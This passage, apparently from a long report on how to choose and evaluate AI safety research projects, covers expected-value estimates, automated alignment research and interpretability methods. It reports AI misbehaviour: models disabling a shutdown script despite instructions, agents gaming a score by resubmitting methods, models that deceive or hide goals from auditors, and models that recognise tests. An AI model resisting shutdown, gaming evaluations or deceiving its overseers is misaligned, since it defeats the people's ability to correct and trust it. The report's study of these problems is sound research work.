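Each probability is conditional on those before it, so P(used) is the chance that somebody acts on the result if it is true and relevant. Somebody else would often do the work later, so P(not done anyway) usually has to represent the share of the benefit that would be lost without the project. The size of the effect is how much the risk would fall if every link held. It has no agreed unit, so the formula is better for comparing projects than for valuing a single one. Expected harm is the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by its size, added up over all the outcomes.

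This example compares two projects, using invented inputs. Project A is excellent work with no particular user. Project B is sound but less thorough, and a developer has asked for it.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| P(true) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| P(relevant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(used) | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| P(in time) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(not done anyway) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Product | 0.0144 | 0.0448 |

B's estimated value is about three times A's, even though B is more likely to be wrong and more likely to lose its value because someone else would have done it (60%, compared with 20% for A). A is the better choice only if its effect would be more than 3.1 times as large as B's.

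The table also shows where extra effort would help. Making A's result certain to be correct would raise its value by only 11%, because P(true) is already 0.9. Doubling its chance of use from 5% to 10% would double its value. The 11% may understate the benefit of quality, since better work may also attract users. But if the same improvements raised the chance of use from 5% to 6%, the total gain would still be only 33%.

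Harm can easily outweigh these small products. A 5% chance of harm as large as the intended benefit would subtract 0.05 from B's 0.0448, leaving it worse than doing nothing. The same danger might matter less for A. If harm arises only when somebody uses the result, A's chance of harm would be about 0.6%, because its chance of use is 5% rather than B's 40%. A's value would stay positive, at roughly 0.008. B's higher chance of use therefore makes it both more valuable and more dangerous, whether the danger is misplaced trust or faster progress in capabilities.

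### Why a few projects matter most

Some safety researchers argue more generally that nobody should choose people or ideas on a single strength, because the factors behind a project's or a researcher's success multiply. Sums of several varying quantities tend to cluster around an average, but products have a long tail, with many small values and a few very large ones. On this view, a researcher's output depends on time, drive, computing power, collaborators, taste and creativity, so somebody with superb taste and no time will produce almost nothing.

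A simplified case with 32 projects, one for each way of setting five links to either 0.8 or 0.2, shows how strong the effect is. The project with all five links at 0.8 has a product of 0.33, about a thousand times that of the project with all five at 0.2, and accounts for a third of the value of the whole set. Together with the five projects that have exactly one link at 0.2, it accounts for 74%.

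Projects with no very weak link are worth looking for, even if none of their links is outstanding. A funder who ranks proposals only by technical quality will often miss them. In the simplified case, half the projects score 0.8 for truth, and most of those are weak on at least two other links.

The argument depends on every link being necessary and on the links differing widely between projects. If every project in a field had about the same chance of use, ranking by quality would work well enough. The argument also doesn't show how accurately a funder can estimate the links.

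### Asking before starting

Project A's 5% chance of use is an average over cases the researcher hasn't yet told apart. Perhaps one in six projects like A has a user with a 30% chance of adopting it, and the other five have no user. If the researcher can learn which kind a project is from one conversation with the likely user, they can drop five in six before doing any of the work.

The sixth project is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0864, almost twice as much as B. Without the conversations, a researcher would have to carry out all six projects to get the same expected benefit. If each project takes a year, that means six years instead of one year and six conversations. Even if each conversation took a week to arrange and hold, a researcher who searched this way would still produce about 70% more expected benefit per month than one who worked on projects like B.

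Real conversations are less informative, partly because people are polite. Suppose that one in five of the people who would never use the result say they might. Of 30 projects, the five with a real user get an encouraging answer, but so do five of the 25 without one. Half of the ten encouraging answers then have no real user behind them, so an encouraging answer means a 15% chance of use instead of 30%. The project's value falls to 0.0432, roughly level with B. Asking is still worthwhile, since it has tripled the original estimate and takes only a few conversations. Requesting a small commitment, such as an hour spent testing an early version, would filter out some of the answers that are only polite.

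### Where multiplication misleads

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these together gives less than a 2% chance of winning the nomination. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method gave a 25% chance, but prediction markets had him at 74%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the estimate for the fifth should be higher than 50%.

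Trump went on to win, but one surprising result doesn't prove a forecast wrong. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence of a mistake. Some people call this kind of error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, and the error comes from using numbers that don't take the earlier stages into account.

Links in a research project are correlated in the same way. Suppose a developer's audit team is equally likely to be keen or indifferent. A keen team has a 70% chance of using a result and, if it does, a 90% chance of using it in time. For an indifferent team, the chances are 10% and 30%. The chance of timely use is half of 63% plus half of 3%, or 33%. Multiplying the average chances for the two links, 40% and 60%, gives only 24%. A researcher who estimates the links separately will miss that a team that uses the result is more likely to be keen, and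 so more likely to use it in time.

Correlation can also make a naive product too high. A developer that badly wants something is more likely to use it, but its own staff would also be more likely to do the work anyway. Someone who gave project B a 0.4 for use and copied A's 0.8 for the counterfactual would have mistakenly doubled B's estimated value.

Dividing a route too finely also causes trouble, because few people feel comfortable writing 0.97, even for a step that almost always succeeds. If a researcher splits uptake into five steps and gives each a cautious 0.7, the product is 17%. With two steps, the same project would get 49%. Some of the steps may also be unnecessary, as when a researcher counts "the paper is accepted by a conference" although the users would work from a draft.

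A single chain also understates the value of work that could succeed in several ways. A general method might interest ten users, each with a 5% chance of adopting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one adopts it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, the same as B's chance with its one keen customer. However, ten developers facing the same costs will tend to decide alike, so the true figure is lower. One adoption out of ten may also bring only part of the benefit. The best remedy is to write out each important route separately and add up their expected benefits, counting any shared benefit only once. This can overstate the work's value if an enthusiast keeps inventing routes, since ten implausible ones can add up to a large total.

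Rare, very large effects are harder to estimate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an effect 100 times the size of B's is worth 0.1, more than twice B's value. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it is worth 0.01, less than A. No researcher can reliably tell these probabilities apart, so for work valued mainly for its chance of a breakthrough, the estimate mostly reflects what the researcher already believed.

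People also tend to estimate the effect's size by dividing a field's total achievement by the number of people in it. That gives the average contribution, but the next person to join usually adds less. If each doubling of a field's size produces the same gain, the 101st researcher adds only about a fifth of the average. Nobody knows how quickly contributions really shrink as a field grows, and a newcomer who is exceptional or brings a missing skill could add more. But a researcher deciding whether to join the 50 to 100 people working on sparse coding should at least start with an estimate well below the average.

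All the inputs are guesses, so a result such as 0.0448 looks far more precise than it is. If A's chance of use could be anywhere from 2% to 15%, and B's from 20% to 60%, A's value might be as high as 0.043 and B's as low as 0.022, so the ranking could be wrong.

The formula is still useful for finding which guess the decision depends on. With the other inputs fixed, A beats B if A's chance of use is above about 16%. A researcher doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 3% or 6%, because B is the better choice either way. If the plausible range includes values on both sides of 16%, the chance of use is the next thing to investigate, and another week spent refining P(true) would be wasted.

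### Arriving too late

A project's estimated impact is lower if its result might come after the decision it was meant to influence, or if someone else might produce the same result soon enough that the project makes little difference.

The chance that a result arrives in time depends on how long adoption takes as well as the research. If the research takes 12 months and the user needs another six to put it into practice, the result must still be relevant after 18 months. With a 3% chance each month that the decision is made or the model becomes obsolete, the result has a 58% chance of arriving in time. Cutting the research to six months raises this to 69%, which increases the project's value by a fifth. Halving the research time would therefore not be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a correct result from 90% to 70%, unless the researchers had a good use for the six months they saved.

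For slower work, the estimate depends on when the result is needed. A theorist might give a research programme a 5% chance of producing a usable method within five years and a 10% chance within 20. If advanced AI arrives in six years, only the 5% is relevant. The written route should therefore include the date by which the result is needed and what the work would be worth if it had only partly succeeded by then.

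AI now makes both kinds of timing harder to judge. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because capabilities work has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a model that its author calls highly uncertain. If it is right, slow human projects have less time than the researchers running them expect. But the same reasoning implies that safety research with clear feedback should be easy to automate, and there is now some direct evidence of that.

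### When AI agents can do the work

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could devise training methods that fix known faults in language models. They chose ten faults with public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, social bias and concealing uncertainty. The models to be fixed were small, with about two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

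For each fault, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The rules forbade using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.

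The score was based on how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so this measure favors methods that make progress on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

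The agents made progress on all ten faults. For every fault, their highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better than the original model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

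Twenty-eight human researchers also submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults. They averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults, and they could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human cost $150. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $128, not counting the processors used for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

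Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest. The agents could test an idea, see the score and try again, whereas the humans had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck must have inflated it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to overtake the humans. Two of the three researchers were based at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents were Anthropic's product. The experiment supports the claim that agents can cheaply produce good methods for measured faults more strongly than the claim that they are better researchers than humans.

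There is some evidence that the approach extends to stronger systems. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version's score on an audit of the ten faults rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten faults.

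### Choosing human work after that

For projects that the agents can do, the obvious change is a lower P(not done anyway). If B is a new training method to reduce sycophancy, the developer that asked for it may be able to get one from its agents in a weekend. Cutting that probability from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces B's product to 0.0112, below A's 0.0144, even though B would be as sound and as useful to the developer as before. A researcher who made the estimate in 2024 and never revised it would now be working on the wrong project.

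Work that the agents depend on may become more valuable at the same time. Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans then refine what the agents find. Agents have no score to improve when a fault has no benchmark, which can happen because the fault is new or rare, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Someone who turns a handful of worrying transcripts into a reliable test lets agents start on the fault the same day. The forecast about automation also recommends working now on benchmarks, small demonstrations of misalignment and research proposals. Bad benchmarks become more harmful too, because agents will optimise for them much faster than people would.

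Suggesting methods looks like a weaker use of human time. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. All the agents had read the same survey of human research, so the comparison doesn't show that such research was useless to them. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, one run with the survey achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement and one run without it achieved 20.7%. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be chance. If it's real, a safety paper can now have an effect through an agent that reads it and builds on it, even if no engineer does.

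*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the claim, sometimes used to dismiss present research, that most relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", when powerful AI can do it, and that work done now is marginal. The author suspects that people say this because they lack ideas, but concedes that it has some logic. Whether the claim is right depends on how early human work combines with later AI work. If AI systems will produce 1,000 units of safety research, ten more from humans today add 1%. But if the human work makes the later research 5% more effective, by supplying better tests or clearer concepts, it adds 50 units. Someone who expects most research to be automated should therefore prefer projects whose results can be used in later research.

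Much safety research has no score, which makes human judgement harder to replace. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could fail even if no AI system sabotages it. Many important alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so the results might look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. This is worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can stop.

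In the formula's terms, agents can produce enormously more results while nobody knows P(true) for any of them. Work that lets people check such results, or turns a vague question into a testable one, would then be valuable. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, even though the scores were clear. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitor caught these cases, but the agents were not trying very hard to hide them.

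Researchers can start automating safety work before agents can do all of it. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes between automating a process that humans have designed and automating research itself, including the ideas. Its author thought that many safety processes were ready for automation but was much more sceptical about automating research. The agents in the August 2026 study fall in between, since they came up with their own methods within a process that humans had designed in detail.

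An agent trial can serve the same purpose as the conversation with a user when a project addresses a fault that already has good benchmarks. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 at the study's rate, plus the cost of the processors. If the agents close most of the gap, the researcher has saved a year. If they make no progress, the project is less likely to happen without a human, and the failed attempts may show why it is difficult.

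## Turning a route into a research question

Even when a route to impact and an estimate of its value show that a project is worth doing, the researcher still has to choose which experiment to run. The goal of helping auditors catch models that deceive their testers covers hundreds of possible experiments, most of which would help nobody. Interpretability researchers have argued in public about how to choose since at least 2022, and by the end of 2025 a team at Google DeepMind had reorganised its work around one answer.

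### Nineteen theories of impact

While working at Anthropic, Neel Nanda compiled *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), a list of 19 arguments he had heard for how mechanistic interpretability would reduce existential risk. The list includes familiar uses, such as auditing for deception, and less familiar ones, such as studying how an AI system solves a problem and then using the solution without deploying the system. Another argument is that the field may not need a theory of impact, because understanding these systems is almost certain to help.

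A small discussion group rated the arguments out of ten. Speeding up other alignment research scored highest, followed by auditing for deception and auditing in general. Better regulation and cooperation between rival developers scored lowest. Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously, but the two lowest-rated routes depend heavily on people outside the field.

The group also disagreed about when to use interpretability tools. Nanda wanted to keep them for auditing finished models, because he expected training a model against a detector to break the detector. Others preferred to use them during training, to steer a model away from deception before the model became sophisticated enough to hide it.

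Nanda spent one to three hours on the list and didn't try to estimate how likely each route was. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued against most of them. Its broadest claim was that, for almost any purpose, some other method would probably work better than interpretability. According to the essay, if DeepMind ever announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, the discovery would probably have come mostly from ordinary prompting.

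Another argument was that listing every feature in a model and checking for dangerous ones wouldn't reveal whether the model is dangerous, because the danger depends on how features combine and on what the system does in the world. For example, a feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising dangerous guns.

The essay also described audits for deception as out of reach. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception. According to the essay, the field had reached level two. Hubinger had also pointed out that a model may be ready to seize power without having planned to. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle, so an auditor who searched its network for such a plan would not find one.

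In the discussion below the essay, Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. The author answered that this argument proves too much, and that people can only judge a research direction by examining its particular difficulties. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended interpretability more concretely, mainly as a bet on creating new capabilities that alignment researchers could build on.

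Parts of the essay are out of date. A reader pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to compare an ordinary version of GPT-4o with one that had learned to cheat for reward. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but a feature associated with a toxic persona was more active in the cheating version. The essay's author also became more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders.

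The claim that other methods usually work better than interpretability methods has lasted longer. Anyone can test it by choosing a task and comparing the interpretability method with the alternative that takes the fewest resources. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind did this with sparse autoencoders, and most of the results were disappointing.

### A score that kept improving

At any point in a language model, the activations form a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of features:

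activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned in the activations, and the f in front of it is how strongly that feature is present. The dictionary may hold many thousands of features, but nearly all the f's are zero for any one piece of text. Ideally, a person can tell what the few active features represent, such as "French" or "this sounds like a test".

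Training has to balance accuracy against simplicity. In the usual version, it minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features

A larger λ gives a shorter description that matches the activations less well. Researchers therefore compared designs by how accurately each rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features. For part of 2024, the DeepMind team tried to improve this trade-off.

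One way to score accuracy is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how well it still predicts text. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2.0, but is 10.0 with the activations blanked out and 2.4 with the rebuilt ones. The autoencoder has then recovered (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0), or 95%, of the performance lost by blanking them out.

A better design might recover 96%, but the team couldn't say what anyone could do with the extra 1%. A perfect score would have been a great result but looked unrealistic, and the missing 4% might include whatever an auditor was looking for. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

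An autoencoder can also rebuild activations well without finding the features the model uses. Any two directions that aren't parallel can locate a house on a map, so an accurate location doesn't show which way the streets run. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial activations whose true features they already knew, though these may not closely resemble a real model's. Three of the four leading designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for around 71% of the variation in the activations.

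### What the practical tests found

Later in 2024 the team stopped asking whether its autoencoders were close to the right decomposition and started asking what people could do with them. One task was detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks unlike those in the training data.

The standard tool for this is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team compared it with a probe that could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. A classifier built from a few readable features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, so they expected it to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

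Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported in March 2025 that ordinary linear probes beat the autoencoder probes and needed little compute. The ordinary probes were close to perfect, which left little room for autoencoders to do better on this task. The team also got poor results when it used autoencoders to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

A broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), tested probes in difficult conditions and reached a similar conclusion. Autoencoder probes occasionally did best on a particular dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. Autoencoders also looked promising at first for spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well.

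This evidence was only partly independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors, but any bias probably favoured the autoencoders. The two lead authors recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) that they wanted the method to succeed, and that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. They suspect that reconstruction accuracy is a poor proxy for usefulness on the tasks people care about.

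Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. While studying why models make things up, two scholars in the MATS programme came across autoencoder features that seemed to show whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. The autoencoder hadn't been trained to find this distinction. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

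Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this difference explains the conflicting results. They say sparse autoencoders may be weak for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering new ones. The rule has exceptions. In one study, autoencoders seemed to outperform other methods at detecting personal information, a known concept, but did worse than them when all the text was in English.

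The DeepMind team cut its basic research on autoencoders in 2025 because it thought the method wasn't useful enough to justify the effort the field was spending on it. Plenty of people kept working on autoencoders, and the team's decision doesn't mean they all should have stopped. The team doubts that studying reconstruction scores would have let it make its decision with any confidence.

### From a route to a task

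In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew general lessons from this experience. The team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and now chose problems by whether solving them would help prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A companion post lists routes that are less demanding than some of those from 2022. For instance, researchers would collect evidence about why a model did one suspicious thing, rather than prove that the model is safe.

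The procedure for a focused project has five steps:

1. Start from a route to impact and choose a problem that someone must solve along the way. The team calls this problem a *North Star*.
2. Turn it into a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models, with a result they can check.
3. Ask whether success on the task would make you believe that you had made progress on the real problem. If not, choose a different task.
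4. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, steering it or training a probe.
5. Set a date for deciding whether to continue.

Reconstruction accuracy fails at the third step, and a little probability shows why:

odds of real progress after a success = odds before × P(success if progress is real) / P(success if it isn't)

Suppose a team gives autoencoders a 30% chance of turning out useful to auditors. Clever engineers can nearly always improve a reconstruction score, so the team expects an improvement with 90% probability if autoencoders are useful and 80% if they aren't. An improvement would raise the 30% only to about 33%. For the test on unfamiliar jailbreaks, the team expects a win with 70% probability if autoencoders are useful and 10% if they aren't. A win would raise the 30% to 75%, and a loss would lower it to about 13%. These numbers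 are invented, but a researcher can make similar rough guesses before starting. An experiment isn't worth months of work if neither result would change the plan.

The restrictions in a proxy task also affect what success would mean. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the DeepMind team supervised at MATS, wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove. For example, a very capable model might notice hints that it is in training. In their proxy task, every training example contained such a cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by blanking out the parts of the activations that represented the unwanted concept. Their method could also prevent emergent misalignment.

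Google DeepMind warns that work like this has to compete with getting better data, an extremely strong alternative. Developers would also have to make large changes to their training software. The proxy task rules out better data, so success on it matters only where better data isn't an option. A researcher should find out how common those cases are before spending a year on a more refined version.

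### A worked example

The DeepMind team went through most of these steps when it investigated why some models resist being shut down. Its route begins with a frontier model doing something alarming, such as adding a security hole to the code that monitors AI systems. If the model was scheming, the developer needs to raise the alarm and may have to persuade others to take drastic action, but if it was confused, a smaller correction will do. The team's North Star is to tell these explanations apart.

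The researchers' proxy task was a puzzle that was already attracting attention. A model solves maths problems in a computer terminal, requesting them one at a time. It learns that the computer will shut down when the model requests the next problem, leaving some unsolved. The model can access the shutdown script, and models sometimes disable it even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. A good explanation should predict which change to the instructions would stop this.

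Looking inside Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken substantial resources, so the researchers first read its written reasoning. The model seemed to be trying to follow two conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and the other to let the computer shut down. If that was the cause, telling it which instruction came first should make it allow the shutdown. When they added a statement that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time, so they stopped there without using any of the tools their field is known for.

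This success is only weak evidence about the real problem. It shows that alarming behaviour can have an ordinary cause, and that people can sometimes find it in an afternoon of reading. But Gemini described the conflict openly, which a scheming model might avoid doing. The explanation also may not hold for other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change. A harder proxy task would use a model trained to conceal its reasons.

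### When to stop

Nanda's team aims to know within two weeks whether a research direction is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise. The team chose this limit for its own experiments, which are fairly quick, and says that slower work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer. Researchers should set the deadline in advance and preferably review the project with someone outside it. If they still haven't found a way to test their ideas, they can extend the deadline only once, to another fixed date.

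The benefit of an early review depends on how much researchers can learn in two weeks. Suppose that a full project takes 26 weeks and that one direction in five would pay off. Someone who finishes every project completes two a year and can expect 0.4 successes. Someone who reviews each direction after two weeks, and continues only when it looks promising, can expect the following:

| Good directions that look promising at two weeks | Bad directions that do | Expected successes a year |
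|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.86 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.31 |

The review more than doubles the researcher's output when early evidence is reliable, but makes hardly any difference when it is weak. If early results are uninformative, the review does harm by ending good projects at random. The calculation also assumes that new directions are always available.

A two-week limit works well for problems with quick, informative experiments but poorly for deep theoretical questions, which is partly why Richard Ngo objected to the team's change of course. The DeepMind researchers agree that some of the field should do open-ended science, but disagree about how much. They argue only that too many interpretability researchers currently do it, partly because it is the most appealing kind of work. They also find it hard to tell how crowded that work is.

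### Exploring first

A researcher can also start from curiosity, without a task, provided that the subject resembles future AI systems in some important way. They can then look for a task once they find something interesting.

Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin did this when they compared models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The ordinary model could also reconsider competently when given the word "Wait", so it seemed to have the skill but not to use it at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

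People can understand the result of that experiment without believing anything about interpretability, which is what the DeepMind team wants from a final check. Showing that steering a model changes how often it tries blackmail is better evidence than showing that a feature seems to represent blackmail.

Jack Lindsey's small team at Anthropic, which carried out the steering experiments in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, relies more on exploration. Its members pick an interesting question or behaviour and try many tools until they understand what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an idea at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

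Another of Lindsey's projects started with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers, led by Christina Lu, spent a month or two trying things without a precise goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to measure how strongly the model was playing this character. They needed this direction before they could ask something testable, such as whether holding the model to the character made it harder to jailbreak. A limit of two weeks plus one two-week extension might have ended the project before they found it.

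Google DeepMind attributes Lindsey's success to his team's unusually good taste and its early access to new frontier models and private training data. An undirected search is more likely to find something when hardly anyone has looked inside the model before, so a student studying an open model that hundreds of people have already examined has less reason to expect the same result. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on projects that worked. Counting the explorations that led nowhere would show how much of the success came from the method.

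### When researchers game the proxy

A proxy task can stop measuring progress once people work hard to succeed at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind proposal, supports the change of course but calls this its main risk. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that was deceiving people strategically.

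Researchers can check for this by changing whatever they think might be making the test too easy. The team behind the lie detector at the start of this report could delete every open admission from its 100 planted lies and run the detector again. If it now catches 55 instead of 94, it was relying mostly on the admissions. A better precaution is to keep a second set of lies, from a different source, that nobody uses to develop the detector. If the main score keeps rising and the score on the second set doesn't, the detector is no longer getting better at catching lies in general.

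Trying a deliberately crude method is another useful check. In one well-known exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to discover it. The teams could search the training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a model that had acquired its goal another way. The exercise still taught people something about auditing, but finding the goal didn't show that a team could read it from the network. AI agents using newer tools that translate activations into ordinary language have since found the cause of the same model's misbehaviour without its training data.

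Models that researchers have altered for an experiment can be too easy a test for a method. Training a model on one narrow topic leaves strong traces in its activations, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A method that finds those traces may fail on a model whose faults developed during ordinary training. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data removes most of the traces, so a researcher can check whether the method still works on a model trained that way.

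It also helps to optimise a different number from the one researchers want to learn about. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, choosing whichever steering produced the most misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because steering can create bad behaviour as well as uncover it. Lindsey advises optimising the steering to suppress the model's recognition of tests, and measuring the rate of misbehaviour without optimising for it.

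### When scores replace understanding

Proxy tasks may also cause a field to lose interest in anything that doesn't raise a score. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers have learned something real about how a model works and one for whether their method improved some practical result. A method can do well on either without doing well on the other. According to the essay, a field that tries to keep both scores may end up keeping only the practical one, because it is easier to measure.

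The DeepMind team answers that a task can be about understanding. Finding a hidden goal is one such task, and any explanation can provide another if it makes a prediction that might turn out false. For example, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. Checking this prediction tests the explanation, even though the prediction has no practical purpose.

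This deals with much of the worry, but not all of it. The team says its work on how models recognise people and things mattered more for showing that autoencoders can discover the unexpected than for what it revealed about models making things up. It reasons that most facts about today's models won't be directly useful for future ones, but a good method might be. Anyone who expects the facts to carry over to future models should value understanding more than the team does. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes judging explanations both by how well they explain and by what they enable people to do, but this doesn't settle how much weight each criterion should get.

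A researcher can find out whether their understanding of a model is falling behind their ability to steer it by writing down a prediction before each experiment and counting how many come true. Suppose a team's steering method has improved at three reviews in a row, but the team is no better at predicting which prompts the method will fail on. The team has learned to change the model's behaviour without learning much about what produces it. That may be enough for an auditor who only needs the steering to work this month, but an investigator who has to tell a regulator why a model misbehaved would need to know more about the cause.

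## Research with no stated route

The methods in the last two sections all start from a benefit that somebody can describe. Richard Ngo thinks the most valuable research would fail at that first step. He said so in the comments on Google DeepMind's post about choosing interpretability projects by their likely use, and several commenters argued with him.

### Newton's theory of change

Ngo claims that identifying a theory of change in advance is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and then predicting it before they had the theory. He also asks what would have happened if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years, which is roughly when Google DeepMind wants its own research to produce results.

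Ngo had made a similar argument in 2023, in a reply to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that distinguished two ways of choosing what to work on. *Backchaining* starts from a desired result and works back to what someone should do now, as a written route does. *Forward-chaining* starts from whatever gives useful feedback today and follows it. Ngo thought that alignment researchers did too much backchaining and that most other machine learning researchers did too little.

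His second claim is that asking for a route does harm, because it steers people away from the curiosity that often leads to important discoveries. This could happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose a new monitor has benefits worth 4 that its inventors can describe and benefits worth 1 that nobody can foresee. For a study of how networks form concepts, the figures are 1 and 6. A funder who scores only the benefits that applicants describe will choose the monitor, although the study is worth more in total. But nobody can check the 6, and anyone could claim as much for a favourite project. A funder who stops asking for routes needs another way to tell good exploratory work from bad.

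People who share Ngo's view often cite Galileo. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, tells the story in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). In 1609 Galileo heard of a Dutch device for seeing distant things, built his own and improved it from threefold to twentyfold magnification. The Venetian senate saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no military use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, and that researchers should take it even without a practical reason.

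A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the post. So Galileo had no practical use in mind, but he did want to know whether the Earth goes round the Sun. He also had a working telescope, and the observations took him a few nights. His example supports research on major questions with no known use, which is a narrower category than research with no stated purpose.

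### Has the field stopped trying?

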